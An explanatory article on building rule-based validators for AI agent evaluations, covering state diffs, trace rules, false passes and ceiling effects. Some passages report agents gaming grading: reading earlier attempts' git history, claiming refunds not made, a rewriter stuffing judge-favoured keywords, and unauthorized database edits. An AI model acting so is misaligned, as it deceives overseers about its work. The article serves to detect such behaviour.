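# Rule-based validators for auditing AI agent outputs, and what to do when every model passes them

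## What a rule-based validator is, and what a ceiling effect is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's order database, to complete a task over many steps. A rule-based validator is a program that grades the result by applying fixed rules to the record of the agent's actions and the final state of its environment. It returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, without calling a model. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, turns written grading criteria into assertions in a script when they have objectively verifiable answers. For looser criteria, such as the look of a web page, it uses a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output.

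Fixed rules are attractive for auditing because an outsider who has the record can recompute the verdict and trace it to a named rule and a piece of evidence. But once every capable model passes all the rules, the scores cluster at the top of the scale and no longer show which model is better. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

In this invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles customer support. Orders 1041 ($40) and 1057 ($25), from different customers, have arrived late. The agent must refund both orders in full, message each customer once, and change nothing else.

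The task consists of that instruction, the starting data and the conditions for success. The agent works on it in a sandbox, a test environment that the evaluator can reset. Here the sandbox is a copy of the shop's database with test orders in it. Outgoing messages are saved in a table there instead of being sent. A run is one attempt that starts from a freshly reset sandbox. Without the reset, leftovers from one attempt can help or hinder the next. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes its model Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (the log of past file versions) from earlier attempts.

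A run can be graded on its trace and its final state. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The final state is the condition of the sandbox when the agent stops. The two can conflict. For example, the agent may end by saying "Both customers have their money back" when the refunds table has only one row. For this reason, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends grading an e-mail task from the log of a mock mail server rather than asking the model whether it sent the message.

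The validator reads the trace, the final state or both. It contains one or more checks, each a single rule that passes or fails. In a strict scheme, a run passes only if every check passes. Anthropic also describes weighted schemes, in which the combined score has to reach a threshold. Whatever the scheme, the score measures the model together with its scaffold, the program that feeds the model its inputs and executes its tool calls.

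Terms vary across the literature. Anthropic calls a run a "trial", a trace a "transcript", the final state an "outcome" and anything that scores a "grader". *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) uses "test oracle", the software-testing term for whatever decides if a program behaved correctly.

### The main kinds of rule

Most validators combine a few kinds of rule. The examples below all come from the invented shop.

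| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact or tolerant match | The refund on order 1041 equals $40.00 (exact); a delivery delay that the agent reports lies within 0.1 days of the true figure (tolerant) |
| Format or schema check | Every refund request carries an order number and an amount with two decimals |
| Unit test | A refund function that a coding agent has repaired returns 40.00 for a $40 order |
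| State difference | The database has gained two refunds and two messages and is otherwise unchanged |
| Rule over the order of actions | The agent opened each order's record before it issued the refund |

A match works for tasks that produce an answer. When an agent only has to look something up, the validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) extract the value from its last message and compare it with the known answer. A schema check catches output that the next program could not read, but it is weaker than a match because a correctly formatted refund of $400.00 to the wrong customer can pass. Unit tests are small programs that call a piece of code with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports from Python projects, uses unit tests to check fixes. A fix passes only if the failing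 tests now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do.

A state difference is the list of records that differ between the sandbox before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) saves every table before and after, matches rows by their primary key (the column that identifies each row) and sorts the changes into added, deleted and modified. In the shop, a correct run adds exactly four rows, two for refunds and two for messages. These required changes are the postcondition, a term from program verification. All other changes are forbidden, and the rule against them is called the frame condition. In *Agent-Diff*, a change fails the run unless an assertion accounts for it or it touches only fields that the task marks as ignored, such as timestamps.

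The frame condition matters because an agent can complete the task and also do something harmful. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on 507 business cases, including retail returns. It compares the final database with a task-specific "golden" state, which exposes duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. In the invented shop, this comparison would expose a second $25 refund on order 1057, which a rule that only checks whether a $25 refund exists would miss.

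Checking the order of actions requires the trace, because an allowed and a disallowed sequence can lead to the same final state. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, enforces 53 hard rules on matters such as the order of events, permission to use a tool, and agreement between confirmed and submitted fields. Its output includes each failed check and the evidence for it. Anthropic warns against generally prescribing a sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. The two positions are compatible. If the shop's policy requires an agent to look at the customer's order before any refund, the validator should enforce that sequence. It should not enforce a sequence only because the task's author happened to follow it.

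### What "deterministic" covers

A validator is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict on the same record. Two ways to check this are to regrade the same records and to read the validator's source code. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which grades code for a game engine with compiled tests, reports that regrading all 1,210 submissions reproduced every verdict. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes an audit of 82 validators for long engineering tasks, totaling about 31,000 lines of Python. None used the network, and none drew a random number in reaching a judgment. Two read the clock, but timing could change the result in only one, which waits for a local service to start.

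In the same work, two models attempted each of the 82 tasks three times under each of four strategies. In 25.3% of the 656 combinations of task, strategy and model, the three runs did not all end the same way. That figure includes variation from the agent's choices, the tools and file-system timing, so it is little evidence about the validators, which give the same verdict whenever the final state is the same.

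A model's results vary between runs even at temperature zero, which in theory makes it choose the most likely next token every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, ten for every task in each configuration. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was reported, and temperature zero did not reliably reduce this variation. They point to floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests as causes. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent then follows a different strategy to the end. *WatchPoint* (2026) found similar variation in web development. With the same model at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail from one run to the next. A score from one run per task is therefore only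 a sample, even when the validator applies fixed rules.

Re-reading a saved final state gives a validator the same record each time, but rebuilding that state by re-executing the agent's recorded actions may not. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a sandbox of simulated everyday apps. With the original settings reconstructed, 42 replays matched the archive in printed output, database changes and verdict. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of that 26-run difference was in printed text, and the difference was only four runs when counting just database changes and verdict. Four silent mismatches are still a good reason to save the final state itself.

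A validator can overwrite the data it is meant to check. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline service, works out the correct final state by running a reference solution, a correct sequence of actions supplied by the task's author. It runs this solution in the database the agent has just used, and Chen found that it never restores the earlier contents. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it reads the agent's final state first. Chen's separate scoring program read the database afterwards, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent. Replaying the tool calls of 4,320 runs against a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%.

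### False passes and false fails

A deterministic validator always gives the same run the same verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. A false pass, which many papers call a false positive, is a wrong run that the validator accepts. A false fail, or false negative, is a correct run that it rejects. If the shop's validator checks only the refunds table, an agent that refunds both orders and then messages one customer three times gets a false pass. If the validator instead requires the exact sentence "Your refund of $40.00 is on its way", an agent that writes "We have refunded your $40" gets a false fail.

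Both happen in benchmarks that people rely on. Some airline tasks in τ-bench are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning only empty responses succeeds on these tasks. It scored 38% overall, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, without looking up a single ticket rule. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* also run before the agent starts, which reveals any task that already passes. This simple precaution solves only part of the problem. It doesn't help with τ-bench's impossible tasks, because the correct outcome there is an unchanged database.

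False fails, where a validator rejects a correct answer, make capable models look weak. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". According to Anthropic, the score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading and the tasks and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold. The jump shows how far a score can be from the ability it is supposed to measure, though it is too large to attribute to rounding alone.

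### The ceiling effect and the low plateau

A survey whose highest income bracket is "over $100,000" cannot distinguish a dentist's income from a billionaire's. Validators likewise cannot distinguish between models that pass every check. The table below shows invented results for five models that attempted each task once in two suites of 50 tasks.

| Model | Refund suite | Incident suite |
|---|---|---|
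| A | 50 of 50 (100%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| B | 49 of 50 (98%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| C | 49 of 50 (98%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| D | 48 of 50 (96%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| E | 48 of 50 (96%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |

On the refund suite, the best model passed only two more tasks than the worst, a difference that chance alone could explain. If five equally good models each had an independent 98% chance of passing any given task, each would score at least 96% about 92% of the time, and all five would do so about two-thirds of the time. But model A could equally be far better than model E at disputed or partial refunds, and a suite without such cases would produce the same table. A ceiling effect occurs when scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between these possibilities. No future model, however good, can score above 100%.

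The incident suite shows a low plateau. The models' scores are just as close together, but more than half the scale lies above them, so a better model could score higher. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. They call a tie further below that score stagnation, which may come from a weakness the models share, noise or faults in the benchmark. By their measure, nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks show saturation.

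Leading models had similarly low scores on ITBench-AA, which tests how well models diagnose faults in computer operations. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test with IBM, reported 47% for Claude Opus 4.7, 46% for GPT-5.5 and 42% for Qwen3.7 Max. Similar scores alone do not show that the models are tied, because that also depends on the number of tasks and how much scores vary between runs.

A suite at its ceiling can no longer rank good models, but its tasks are still useful for catching regressions. Anthropic recommends moving them into a regression suite, where a drop from near 100% signals that something has broken.

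Building an evaluation that avoids a ceiling effect, or recovers from one, has a natural order. The builder first decides which requirements a rule can settle, then writes checks that record the evidence for each verdict, and then tries the validator on runs whose correct verdict is already known. Scores from real models mean little until this is done, but afterward the builder can measure whether they have reached a ceiling. If they have, the builder finds the cause before repairing anything, because every model can pass either when the tasks are too easy or when the checks miss failures. The repair may be harder tasks, stricter checks, or scores for quality, reliability and cost in addition to pass or fail. Safety checks have to be interpreted separately, since a test may find no violations because the agents are safe or because the rule could never have caught one. Some questions will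 remain that no fixed rule can settle.

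## Choosing which requirements to check by rule

For each requirement, the builder of an evaluation has to decide whether a fixed rule, a judge model or a human will grade it. A rule is enough when a fixed procedure can get the exact answer from facts in the record without interpretation. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) contrasts a requirement that a company keep its logs for 24 months, which a few lines of code can check, with a requirement that a disclosure be "adequate", which no amount of code can settle. How hard a requirement is for a person to check doesn't determine whether a rule suits it. For example, a rule suits the tedious job of comparing 10,000 dates, but no rule would catch a rude message that any reader can spot.

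A rule is usually the better choice where one is possible, because it costs little to run and outsiders can audit its verdicts. The exceptions are requirements where a rule would pass wrong work or reject correct work. These are common enough that the builder should consider each requirement separately.

### The parts of auditability

Fixed rules are auditable partly because their verdicts can be recomputed, which matters most when someone doubts the score. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes CrossAudit, a system in which fixed checks and a model both review files that another model wrote. CrossAudit labels a check's finding "verified", because code can reproduce it, and a model's finding "raised", because it is only one reading so far. When work passes, the system saves a receipt that ties the verdict to the exact versions of the files and the rulebook. An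 outsider can recompute the receipt's digest, a kind of fingerprint, from the recorded findings. For the model's findings, a matching digest shows only that nobody has altered them since the receipt was saved.

A judge's verdict can become impossible to reproduce. One of the models Rhodes tested was a version of Claude Sonnet that its provider has since retired, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

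It also helps if the verdict names the check that failed. A developer can find the fault more easily from "second refund on order 1057" than from "Run 12 failed". If 40 runs all fail the same check, the validator's builder also knows which check to inspect for a mistake.

The reader should be able to open the evidence behind a verdict. In CrossAudit's settings for scientific work, every number in a report must cite its source file and quote the relevant text, and a check compares the quote with the file. Anyone who disputes the verdict can look at the same line.

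A builder who archives runs can change a rule and rescore old work without running the agents again. Dong regraded saved findings from two model auditors this way. One auditor caught more defective programs when only findings marked as serious counted, and the other caught more when any finding counted. Rescoring works only if the archive is complete. In another of Dong's studies, a rater's raw replies were stored in a temporary folder and lost, so nobody can now audit the labels based on them.

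Finally, an agent cannot use persuasion to pass a rule-based check, while judge models are more easily manipulated. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic graders, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases led four judge models to accept wrong answers at average rates of 6.0% to 80.6%. An agent can still cheat a rule by tampering with the data the rule reads or finding the answer key.

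### Cost and speed

According to Rhodes, a check takes microseconds, while a judge takes seconds and consumes tokens. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report what judges cost in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, using 2,464 pass-or-fail criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks in which agents had to produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. Their own judge, Gandalf, graded all the criteria for $9.81 with Gemini 3 Flash, or about 0.4 cents each. A rival judge running on GPT-5.4 cost $144.64. Another sent the agent's entire trace again for every criterion, and the researchers stopped using it with GPT-5.4 after a single task cost $189.

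Each regrading incurs those costs again. An evaluation of five models with ten runs per task would need 50 such passes, costing about $490 at Gandalf's price and $7,200 at the rival's. A rule costs almost nothing to rerun, but someone has to write and test it first. That effort is worthwhile for a requirement that appears in every task, but may not be for one that appears once.

Human grading is the hardest to scale. In the banking study, two bankers graded each criterion and a senior reviewer decided the final label. The annotation budget limited the sample to 24 of the 100 tasks. Most evaluations can use human graders only for a sample of runs, or for the few requirements that nothing else can grade.

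### What a rule misses when every file agrees

A rule can work correctly and still pass a wrong result. To test this, Dong took 74 correct programs from SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, and built a small package around each, with the program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report that cited a source for every number. Dong then copied each package and planted one fault in the copy. In 49 copies, the fault made the files disagree, for example because two digits were swapped in the report but not in the log. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report, off by either a factor of 1,000 or 5%.

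The rule traced every reported number to its source. It flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 consistent ones, in which each wrong number matched its source. A model auditor, from a different vendor than the model that wrote the programs, read each package four times and flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags rested on faulty calculations, and the other 21 were sound.

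The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages, and the rule flagged none. Eight of the 12 flags were right, because the packages contained mistakes that Dong had not intended. Some reports, for instance, stated that the program had read its inputs from a file when the inputs were written into the code. The other four flags were false alarms, including one for a syntax error that did not exist. Models did all the rating in this work, so no human has confirmed which flags were right.

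Another fixed rule caught consistent errors nearly as well as a model did. Dong also reran each program and compared its output with the report, which caught 70 of the 74 faults, including at least 21 of the 25 consistent ones. In the four it missed, the outputs were so close to zero that the error fell within the comparison's default tolerance. The tracing rule failed because it compared the files only with each other. A builder who can recompute the right answer should do that first, and use a model auditor where recomputation is impossible or too expensive.

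The two kinds of grader also missed different faults in Dong's study of data tables. Of 140 tables with planted faults, a validator written from the tables' documentation flagged 92, the model auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Of 140 clean tables, the validator flagged none and the auditor flagged four. The auditor caught mixed units that the validator had no rule for. In one table, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 as impossible for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometers. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a few lines of code can find. Dong planted the faults and used files small enough for a model to read whole, so the rates may not carry over to larger work with natural errors.

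### Requirements that resist fixed rules

The banking criteria show how much professional work simple rules cannot check. Dücker and colleagues sorted the criteria into nine kinds. The largest, at 21.2%, requires the grader to recalculate a figure such as a valuation multiple. Another 16.2% ask whether a stated value matches the source, and 13.1% ask whether the required sections, files and columns are present. These three kinds seem suited to a program. Visual presentation accounts for 16.5%, and another 5.2% concern required disclosures and whether the written claims fit the analysis.

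Even arithmetic is awkward to check by rule, because each agent lays out its spreadsheet differently. A rule that reads cell C14 will fail a correct spreadsheet that has the same figure on another tab. Checking two criteria of the same kind can require different files and different steps, so the researchers recommend a judge that chooses what to open. Other criteria depend on knowledge that isn't in the rubric, such as which items an accountant would show as negative.

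Reviewers can judge a requirement consistently even when a rule can't check it. The two bankers, working independently, agreed on 92.1% of the verdicts. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82.

Gandalf's verdicts differed from the final human labels on 9.2% of the criteria. The rate was 4.8% for matching stated values, 15.4% for tracing values between files and 16.1% for visual presentation. So the judge was least reliable on visual presentation, which is also the hardest to write a rule for. The study covers one run on each of 24 tasks, and these error rates could differ for other agents or professions.

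### What judges read that parsers miss

There is strong reason to use a judge when an agent answers in its own words, because correct answers take more forms than the author of a parser expects. *TinyV* (2025) examined cases where rule-based checkers had rejected correct answers to mathematics problems. The most common causes of these rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

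Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, found the same problem with answers from a person. The study used 406 questions on Indian financial regulation and a string matcher that allowed for small differences in wording and number format. When a second annotator answered 44 numerical questions, the matcher marked eight answers as disagreeing with the reference, although all eight were equivalent to it. Some included the working or wrote the units or currency differently.

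Pall then scored the same answers from 12 models twice, once with the matcher and once with a judge model. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.273, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With only 12 models, this is not evidence of a reversal (p = 0.39), but it shows no sign of agreement either. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth place under the matcher (76.1%) to first under the judge (94.8%).

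The judge was phi4-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, and its ranking isn't the true one. On 174 answers where it disagreed with a second judge, human reviewers sided with phi4-mini only 43.1% of the time. Which score to use depends on what the evaluation is for. An answer in the wrong format is a real failure if another program will parse the agent's output, but rejecting it is a false fail if the aim is to test whether the model can work out the answer.

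Pall also tried keeping the matcher and having a judge review the answers it rejected. Scores rose from a range of 75.1% to 89.7% to a range of 94.1% to 98.0%, and the model in last place moved into a tie for first. A judge used this way can only raise scores, so it pushes every model toward 100%, and any wrong answers it passes count as correct in the final score.

### How judges and rules failed in practice

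*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of automatic prompt improvement, in which one model rewrote another's instructions and the software kept the changes that raised the score. The work involved ten test suites, nine on contracts and compliance and one on code quality. Wahi lists 11 ways the scores were misleading.

Several were errors of judgment. One judge scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service never released the memory it allocated and would crash under sustained load. A human expert scored it 1. Another judge failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon in a contract clause, even though the agent had flagged the illegal 36-month term in the same clause. In a third case, the rewriting model learned which keywords a judge favored and had the agent open every explanation with them. The agent's reasoning score rose from 23.1%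 to 80.0%, but it got no better at identifying defects.

Fixed code also caused errors. One rewritten prompt had lost its scoring instructions, so the judge returned no ratings. The parser recorded each missing rating as 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the software kept the broken prompt. Another rule required half the words in a quotation to overlap with the reference, and it rejected correct quotations that left out standard phrases. The labels were sometimes wrong too. After an import error marked a faulty contract as compliant, the rewriting model deleted the agent's correct tax rules to match the label.

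Wahi recommends treating judges' verdicts as advice and never letting a judge's approval override a failed mechanical check. The report describes the failures well but cannot show how common they are, because all the models came from one family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. In the code-quality suite, engineers set the reference scores for 15 of the 54 code directories and a model tuned to their scores labeled the other 39, so a judge's "accuracy" on most of that suite is its agreement with another model.

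### Whether a model can sort the requirements

A builder with hundreds of requirements could ask a model which ones a program can check, but the answer may depend on the model. Rhodes put that question to Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, one condition at a time. The models' answers matched almost perfectly on clear cases but often differed on conditions taken from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. Two models tended to send too much to code, and the other two too much to a judge.

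The test closest to an agent evaluation used 73 conditions from the rules of one deployed credit agent. All four models tended to call conditions checkable by a program, even when they weren't. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgment, Claude Opus called 29% checkable and GPT-4o called 71% checkable. Trusting only unanimous answers helped only modestly. The four models agreed that 41 conditions were checkable and were wrong about seven of them, a precision of 83%, compared with 67% for labeling every condition checkable.

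Field names may explain part of the error. One rule forbids the agent to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so a database lookup only confirms what the agent has claimed, even though the name makes a lookup seem sufficient.

These percentages come from only 24 conditions, so their confidence intervals are about 35 percentage points wide. The reference labels also count rules marked as needing both code and judgment as judgment rules, and without that choice only four conditions remain in the group. Compared with one person's sorting of 53 whole FINRA rules, the models erred in the opposite direction and sent 45% to 85% of the checkable rules to a judge. The four models are also old. Rhodes later added a model trained to reason before answering, which did worse on the credit agent's rules, but it was a small open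 model, so its result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

Using a model judge to compare dates wastes a model call, but using code to check a requirement that needs judgment can let violations pass on every run without anyone noticing. A test suite has a fixed list of requirements, so a human can decide once, before the first run, which ones go to code and which go to a judge. A model can draft the sorting, as long as someone reviews every requirement it assigned to code.

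### A decision procedure

For each requirement, the builder can work through five steps:

1. Divide it into conditions that can pass or fail separately.
2. Ask whether facts in the record settle each condition. If it contains a word such as "fair" or "serious", see whether the task's author can settle the matter in advance for this task's data and store the answer.
3. Find evidence that the agent could not have written, or recompute the value from such evidence.
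4. Consider how many forms a correct answer can take. If there are many, tell the agent to put the answer in a named field, or use a judge.
5. Give the remaining conditions to a judge if informed people would agree on the verdict, and to a human if they would not or if a mistake would be costly.

The table applies these steps to six requirements for the invented shop's support agent.

| Requirement | Grader | Evidence |
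|---|---|---|
| Refund both late orders in full | Rule | The refunds table |
| Report the correct average delivery delay | Rule | A named answer field, compared with a figure recomputed from the carrier's records |
| Give store credit only to customers who agreed to it | Rule | The credits table, compared with the author's list of customers who agreed |
| Explain the delay clearly and courteously | Judge | The message that the customer received |
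| Send the safety team an accurate account of any dangerous fault within 24 hours | Rule for recipient and time, judge for accuracy | The message log; the customer's complaint beside the agent's account |
| Offer fair compensation in an unusual hardship case | Human | The full conversation, the payment and the shop's policy |

The delivery delay has to come from the carrier's records because the agent's notes could repeat the same wrong figure, as in Dong's consistent packages. The named field removes the parsing problem, and an agent that ignores it has failed to follow an explicit instruction.

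A rule can check whether a customer agreed to store credit, even though customers can agree in many different words, because the test's author wrote their messages and can store a list of who agreed. If a language model plays the customers and improvises their replies, the list no longer works, and a judge has to read what they wrote. The grader should not rely on the agent's account in either case, because an agent can say it refused a change while making it.

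The safety requirement needs both kinds of grader. Rhodes gives a similar example, a duty to disclose "material" conflicts of interest within three business days. A rule can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, but deciding what counts as material takes judgment. In the shop, the author can mark in advance which complaints describe a dangerous fault. A rule then checks that a message about each one reached the safety team in time. Such rules can also check the order of events, as CXBench's do. The judge then only has to decide whether the agent's account matches the complaint.

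The run passes this requirement only if both parts pass. An account that arrives after two days fails however well it is written, so the builder can skip the call to the judge. If the rule is wrong, for example because it counts a message sent at 23 hours as late, the builder should correct it and rescore the archived runs. Letting the judge overrule the rule would hide the error and leave the judge to decide whether the next late message passes.

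## Writing the checks and recording their evidence

After deciding which requirements to check with code, the builder writes the checks. For a task like the refund example, most of them test the state difference. Others apply rules to the trace or to text, and cover requirements that can't be checked from the state difference. Every check also has to save its evidence.

### Comparing the database before and after

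In outline, the state checks for the refund task look like this:

```
before = save_every_table()      # right after the reset
run_agent()
after  = save_every_table()      # before deleting the sandbox

changes = compare(before, after)
    match rows by primary key
    ignore orders.last_viewed_at, refunds.created_at, messages.sent_at

expected =
    1 new row in refunds:  order 1041, $40.00, to the card that paid
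    1 new row in refunds:  order 1057, $25.00, to the card that paid
    1 new row in messages: to the customer of order 1041, any text
    1 new row in messages: to the customer of order 1057, any text

for each item in expected:
    found = the changes that fit this item
    check that found holds exactly 1 change
    mark found as explained

check that no unexplained change remains
```

In a correct run, each of the four new rows fits one item. An agent that refunds order 1057 twice fails that item's check because two rows fit the item. An agent that refunds $400.00 on order 1041 fails two checks, because no row fits the first item and the $400.00 row fits nothing on the list. An agent that does everything right but also cancels order 1060 fails only the last check.

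The last check enforces the frame condition. It is called a closed-world rule because it forbids every change that isn't on the list of allowed changes. A list of forbidden changes would work only if the builder foresaw every kind of harm an agent could do.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) shows that narrower checks can miss unauthorized changes. Its tool, AgentRelBench, compares whole databases after agents have worked in a simulated company. One task asks the agent to reopen an incident and to advance a change request that lacks a review board's approval. The agent should reopen the incident and leave the change request alone. The task's success checks look only at whether the incident is open and whether the change request still has its old status. The full comparison found unauthorized changes in 58 runs, and the success checks passed 21 of them. In most of those 21, the agent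 had left the status alone but edited a description, a plan or a note.

Some of these edits may be harmless. A manager might welcome a note explaining why the request is on hold, but Khurdi's list doesn't allow one. The number of violations under a closed-world rule therefore depends on the list as well as the agent.

The "after" copy of the database has to be complete, which is easy to get wrong. Khurdi found that the environment's database tool returned at most 100 rows, without warning, for any query that set no limit, so damage in rows beyond the first 100 could have gone unseen. AgentRelBench now sets a large limit for every table and stops with an error if a table reaches it. Copying one test database of 18 tables and 10,633 rows took 0.3 seconds, so speed is no reason to copy only the tables that the task mentions.

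Matching by primary key makes row sequence irrelevant and lets the program report an edited amount as one modified row instead of a deletion and an addition. The database generates the keys of new rows, so the expected list describes those rows by their contents. The description has to name every field that matters. If it gave only the order and the amount, a refund to a stranger's card would pass. Any message text passes here because a judge model grades it separately.

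A rule that allows changes to an existing row should identify the row by fields that never change. Suppose a task asks the agent to change order 1041 from "late" to "refunded", and the rule allows edits to any order whose status is "late". AgentRelBench checks such conditions against the row as it stands after the edit. The status is then "refunded", so the rule no longer matches and the correct edit looks like a violation. Identifying the row by its order number avoids this.

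### Finding the columns to ignore

Some columns differ between two correct runs for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. In the shop, opening an order updates its `last_viewed_at` time. Without an exception for that column, every agent that looked at an order before refunding it would fail the closed-world check.

A builder can find these volatile columns by resetting the sandbox several times, replaying the same scripted actions after each reset, and comparing the final databases. Because no model is involved, any difference comes from the environment.

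Khurdi did this with five freshly reset copies. All primary keys, generated ID numbers and links between tables were identical, and only columns that record clock time varied. After this test, Khurdi dropped the idea of matching rows by content and settled on matching them by key. Keys of existing rows always match when both copies come from the same database, but a builder who reuses one saved starting state for many runs needs keys that are the same after every reset.

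Other tests confirmed that each reset restored the same starting data and that work in one copy didn't affect another. Before the main experiment, Khurdi repeated the replay with every tool available in the 20 tasks, 24 that change data and 42 that only read it. The read-only tools changed nothing, and the replay revealed one more volatile column. Khurdi could not inspect the server's internal code, so the tests show only that the environment was repeatable for the actions tried. AgentRelBench also saves the starting data with every batch of runs and raises an error if that data has changed.

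The validator can't detect damage in a column it ignores, so the list of ignored columns should be short. Not every date column is volatile. The shop can ignore the time it stored a refund, but not the date by which the agent promised to pay it. AgentRelBench keeps its list in a data file, separate from the code, where a reviewer can read it without knowing how the comparison works.

### Getting the allowed list right

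An allowed list that is too narrow makes the check report false violations. Suppose the shop's software adds a row to an accounting table whenever anyone issues a refund. If the builder forgot about that table, every correct run would fail. If the builder then allowed any change to the table, the list would be too wide, and an agent that rewrote last month's entries would pass. The list should instead allow one new accounting row per refund, with the matching amount.

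Builders are more likely to notice a list that is too narrow, because the reference solution fails the first time anyone runs it. A list that is too wide only turns failures into passes, which nobody investigates. Khurdi therefore chose defaults that err toward reporting damage. If a task has no allowed list, every change counts as unauthorized, and if the list of volatile columns is missing, every changed column counts. A second person also reviewed each list for both mistakes.

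Some changes, such as adding an internal note to an order, are allowed but not required. The list can cover these with a range of counts, such as "at most one new note on order 1041". Requiring exactly one note would wrongly fail an agent that adds none, and setting no maximum would pass an agent that adds 500.

Even a perfect list covers only what the builder saved. A message sent through an outside mail server won't appear in the comparison, which is why the shop's sandbox stores messages in a table. The comparison also misses actions that the agent undid or attempted without success, so those need a rule that checks the trace.

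### Rules over the trace

The shop requires the agent to look at an order before refunding it. A simple version of the rule would check that the first `open_order` call comes before the first `issue_refund` call. That would pass an agent that opened order 1041 and then refunded both orders. A better version tests each refund separately:

```
for each successful issue_refund call in the trace:
    check that an earlier, successful open_order call
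          named the same order
```

The rule requires a "successful" call because a call that returned an error gave the agent no information. If the agent issued no refunds, the loop has nothing to test, so the validator should record that the rule did not apply. Recording a pass would imply that the agent had followed the procedure.

*CXBench*, the customer-service benchmark with 53 hard rules, does this on a larger scale, with 120 tasks in six regulated fields, from banking to government benefits. In the default mode, the agent prepares a draft, such as a payment dispute, and a simulated customer confirms it. The runtime, the software that connects the agent to the business system, then submits it. The trace gives every event a number and records whether the agent, the customer or the runtime caused it.

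The rules on event order work like the one for the shop. In insurance tasks, for example, the agent must read the policy summary before it checks whether the caller is authorized to report a claim. The rules on tool permissions use the record of who acted, because the runtime may submit a draft and the agent may not. If the agent tries to submit one, the runtime blocks the call and logs the attempt, and the run fails even though the database is unchanged. Other rules compare the fields the customer confirmed with those in the final submission. These would catch an agent that got approval for a $25 refund and submitted one for $52.

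Each rule has a card that gives its source, when it applies, the required behavior, the evidence to look for in the trace, and the test. The cards let an outsider question the rule itself as well as the verdict. For example, the insurance rule comes from a company's workflow, not a regulation, so breaking it doesn't show that the agent broke the law.

*CXBench* joins the rules that apply to a task with "and", so a single failure fails the whole set. This suits mandatory procedures, such as a bank's confirmation step, because good work elsewhere can't make up for skipping one. But one mistaken rule can also fail every run of every task that uses it. To see how much each rule mattered, the researchers removed the rules one at a time and recalculated the scores. Among six of the seven models, only three removals raised any model's number of fully successful runs. Removing the insurance rule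 had the largest effect, raising Qwen3.6-Plus from 18 successes to 24.

Rules can also be wrong for the setup under test. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 submit drafts itself, it succeeded on one of 120 tasks, compared with 25 in the default mode. Some rules still penalized direct submission, even though the new mode required it. Rescoring the runs without those rules gave 22 successes, so the scoring caused most of the drop.

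In *CXBench*, 582 of 840 runs reached the right outcome, but 466 of those failed the process checks. Hard rules caught 137 of the 466, and only the judge model caught the other 329. In a separate comparison, an expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failure verdicts, but the researchers had used those same runs to refine the judge.

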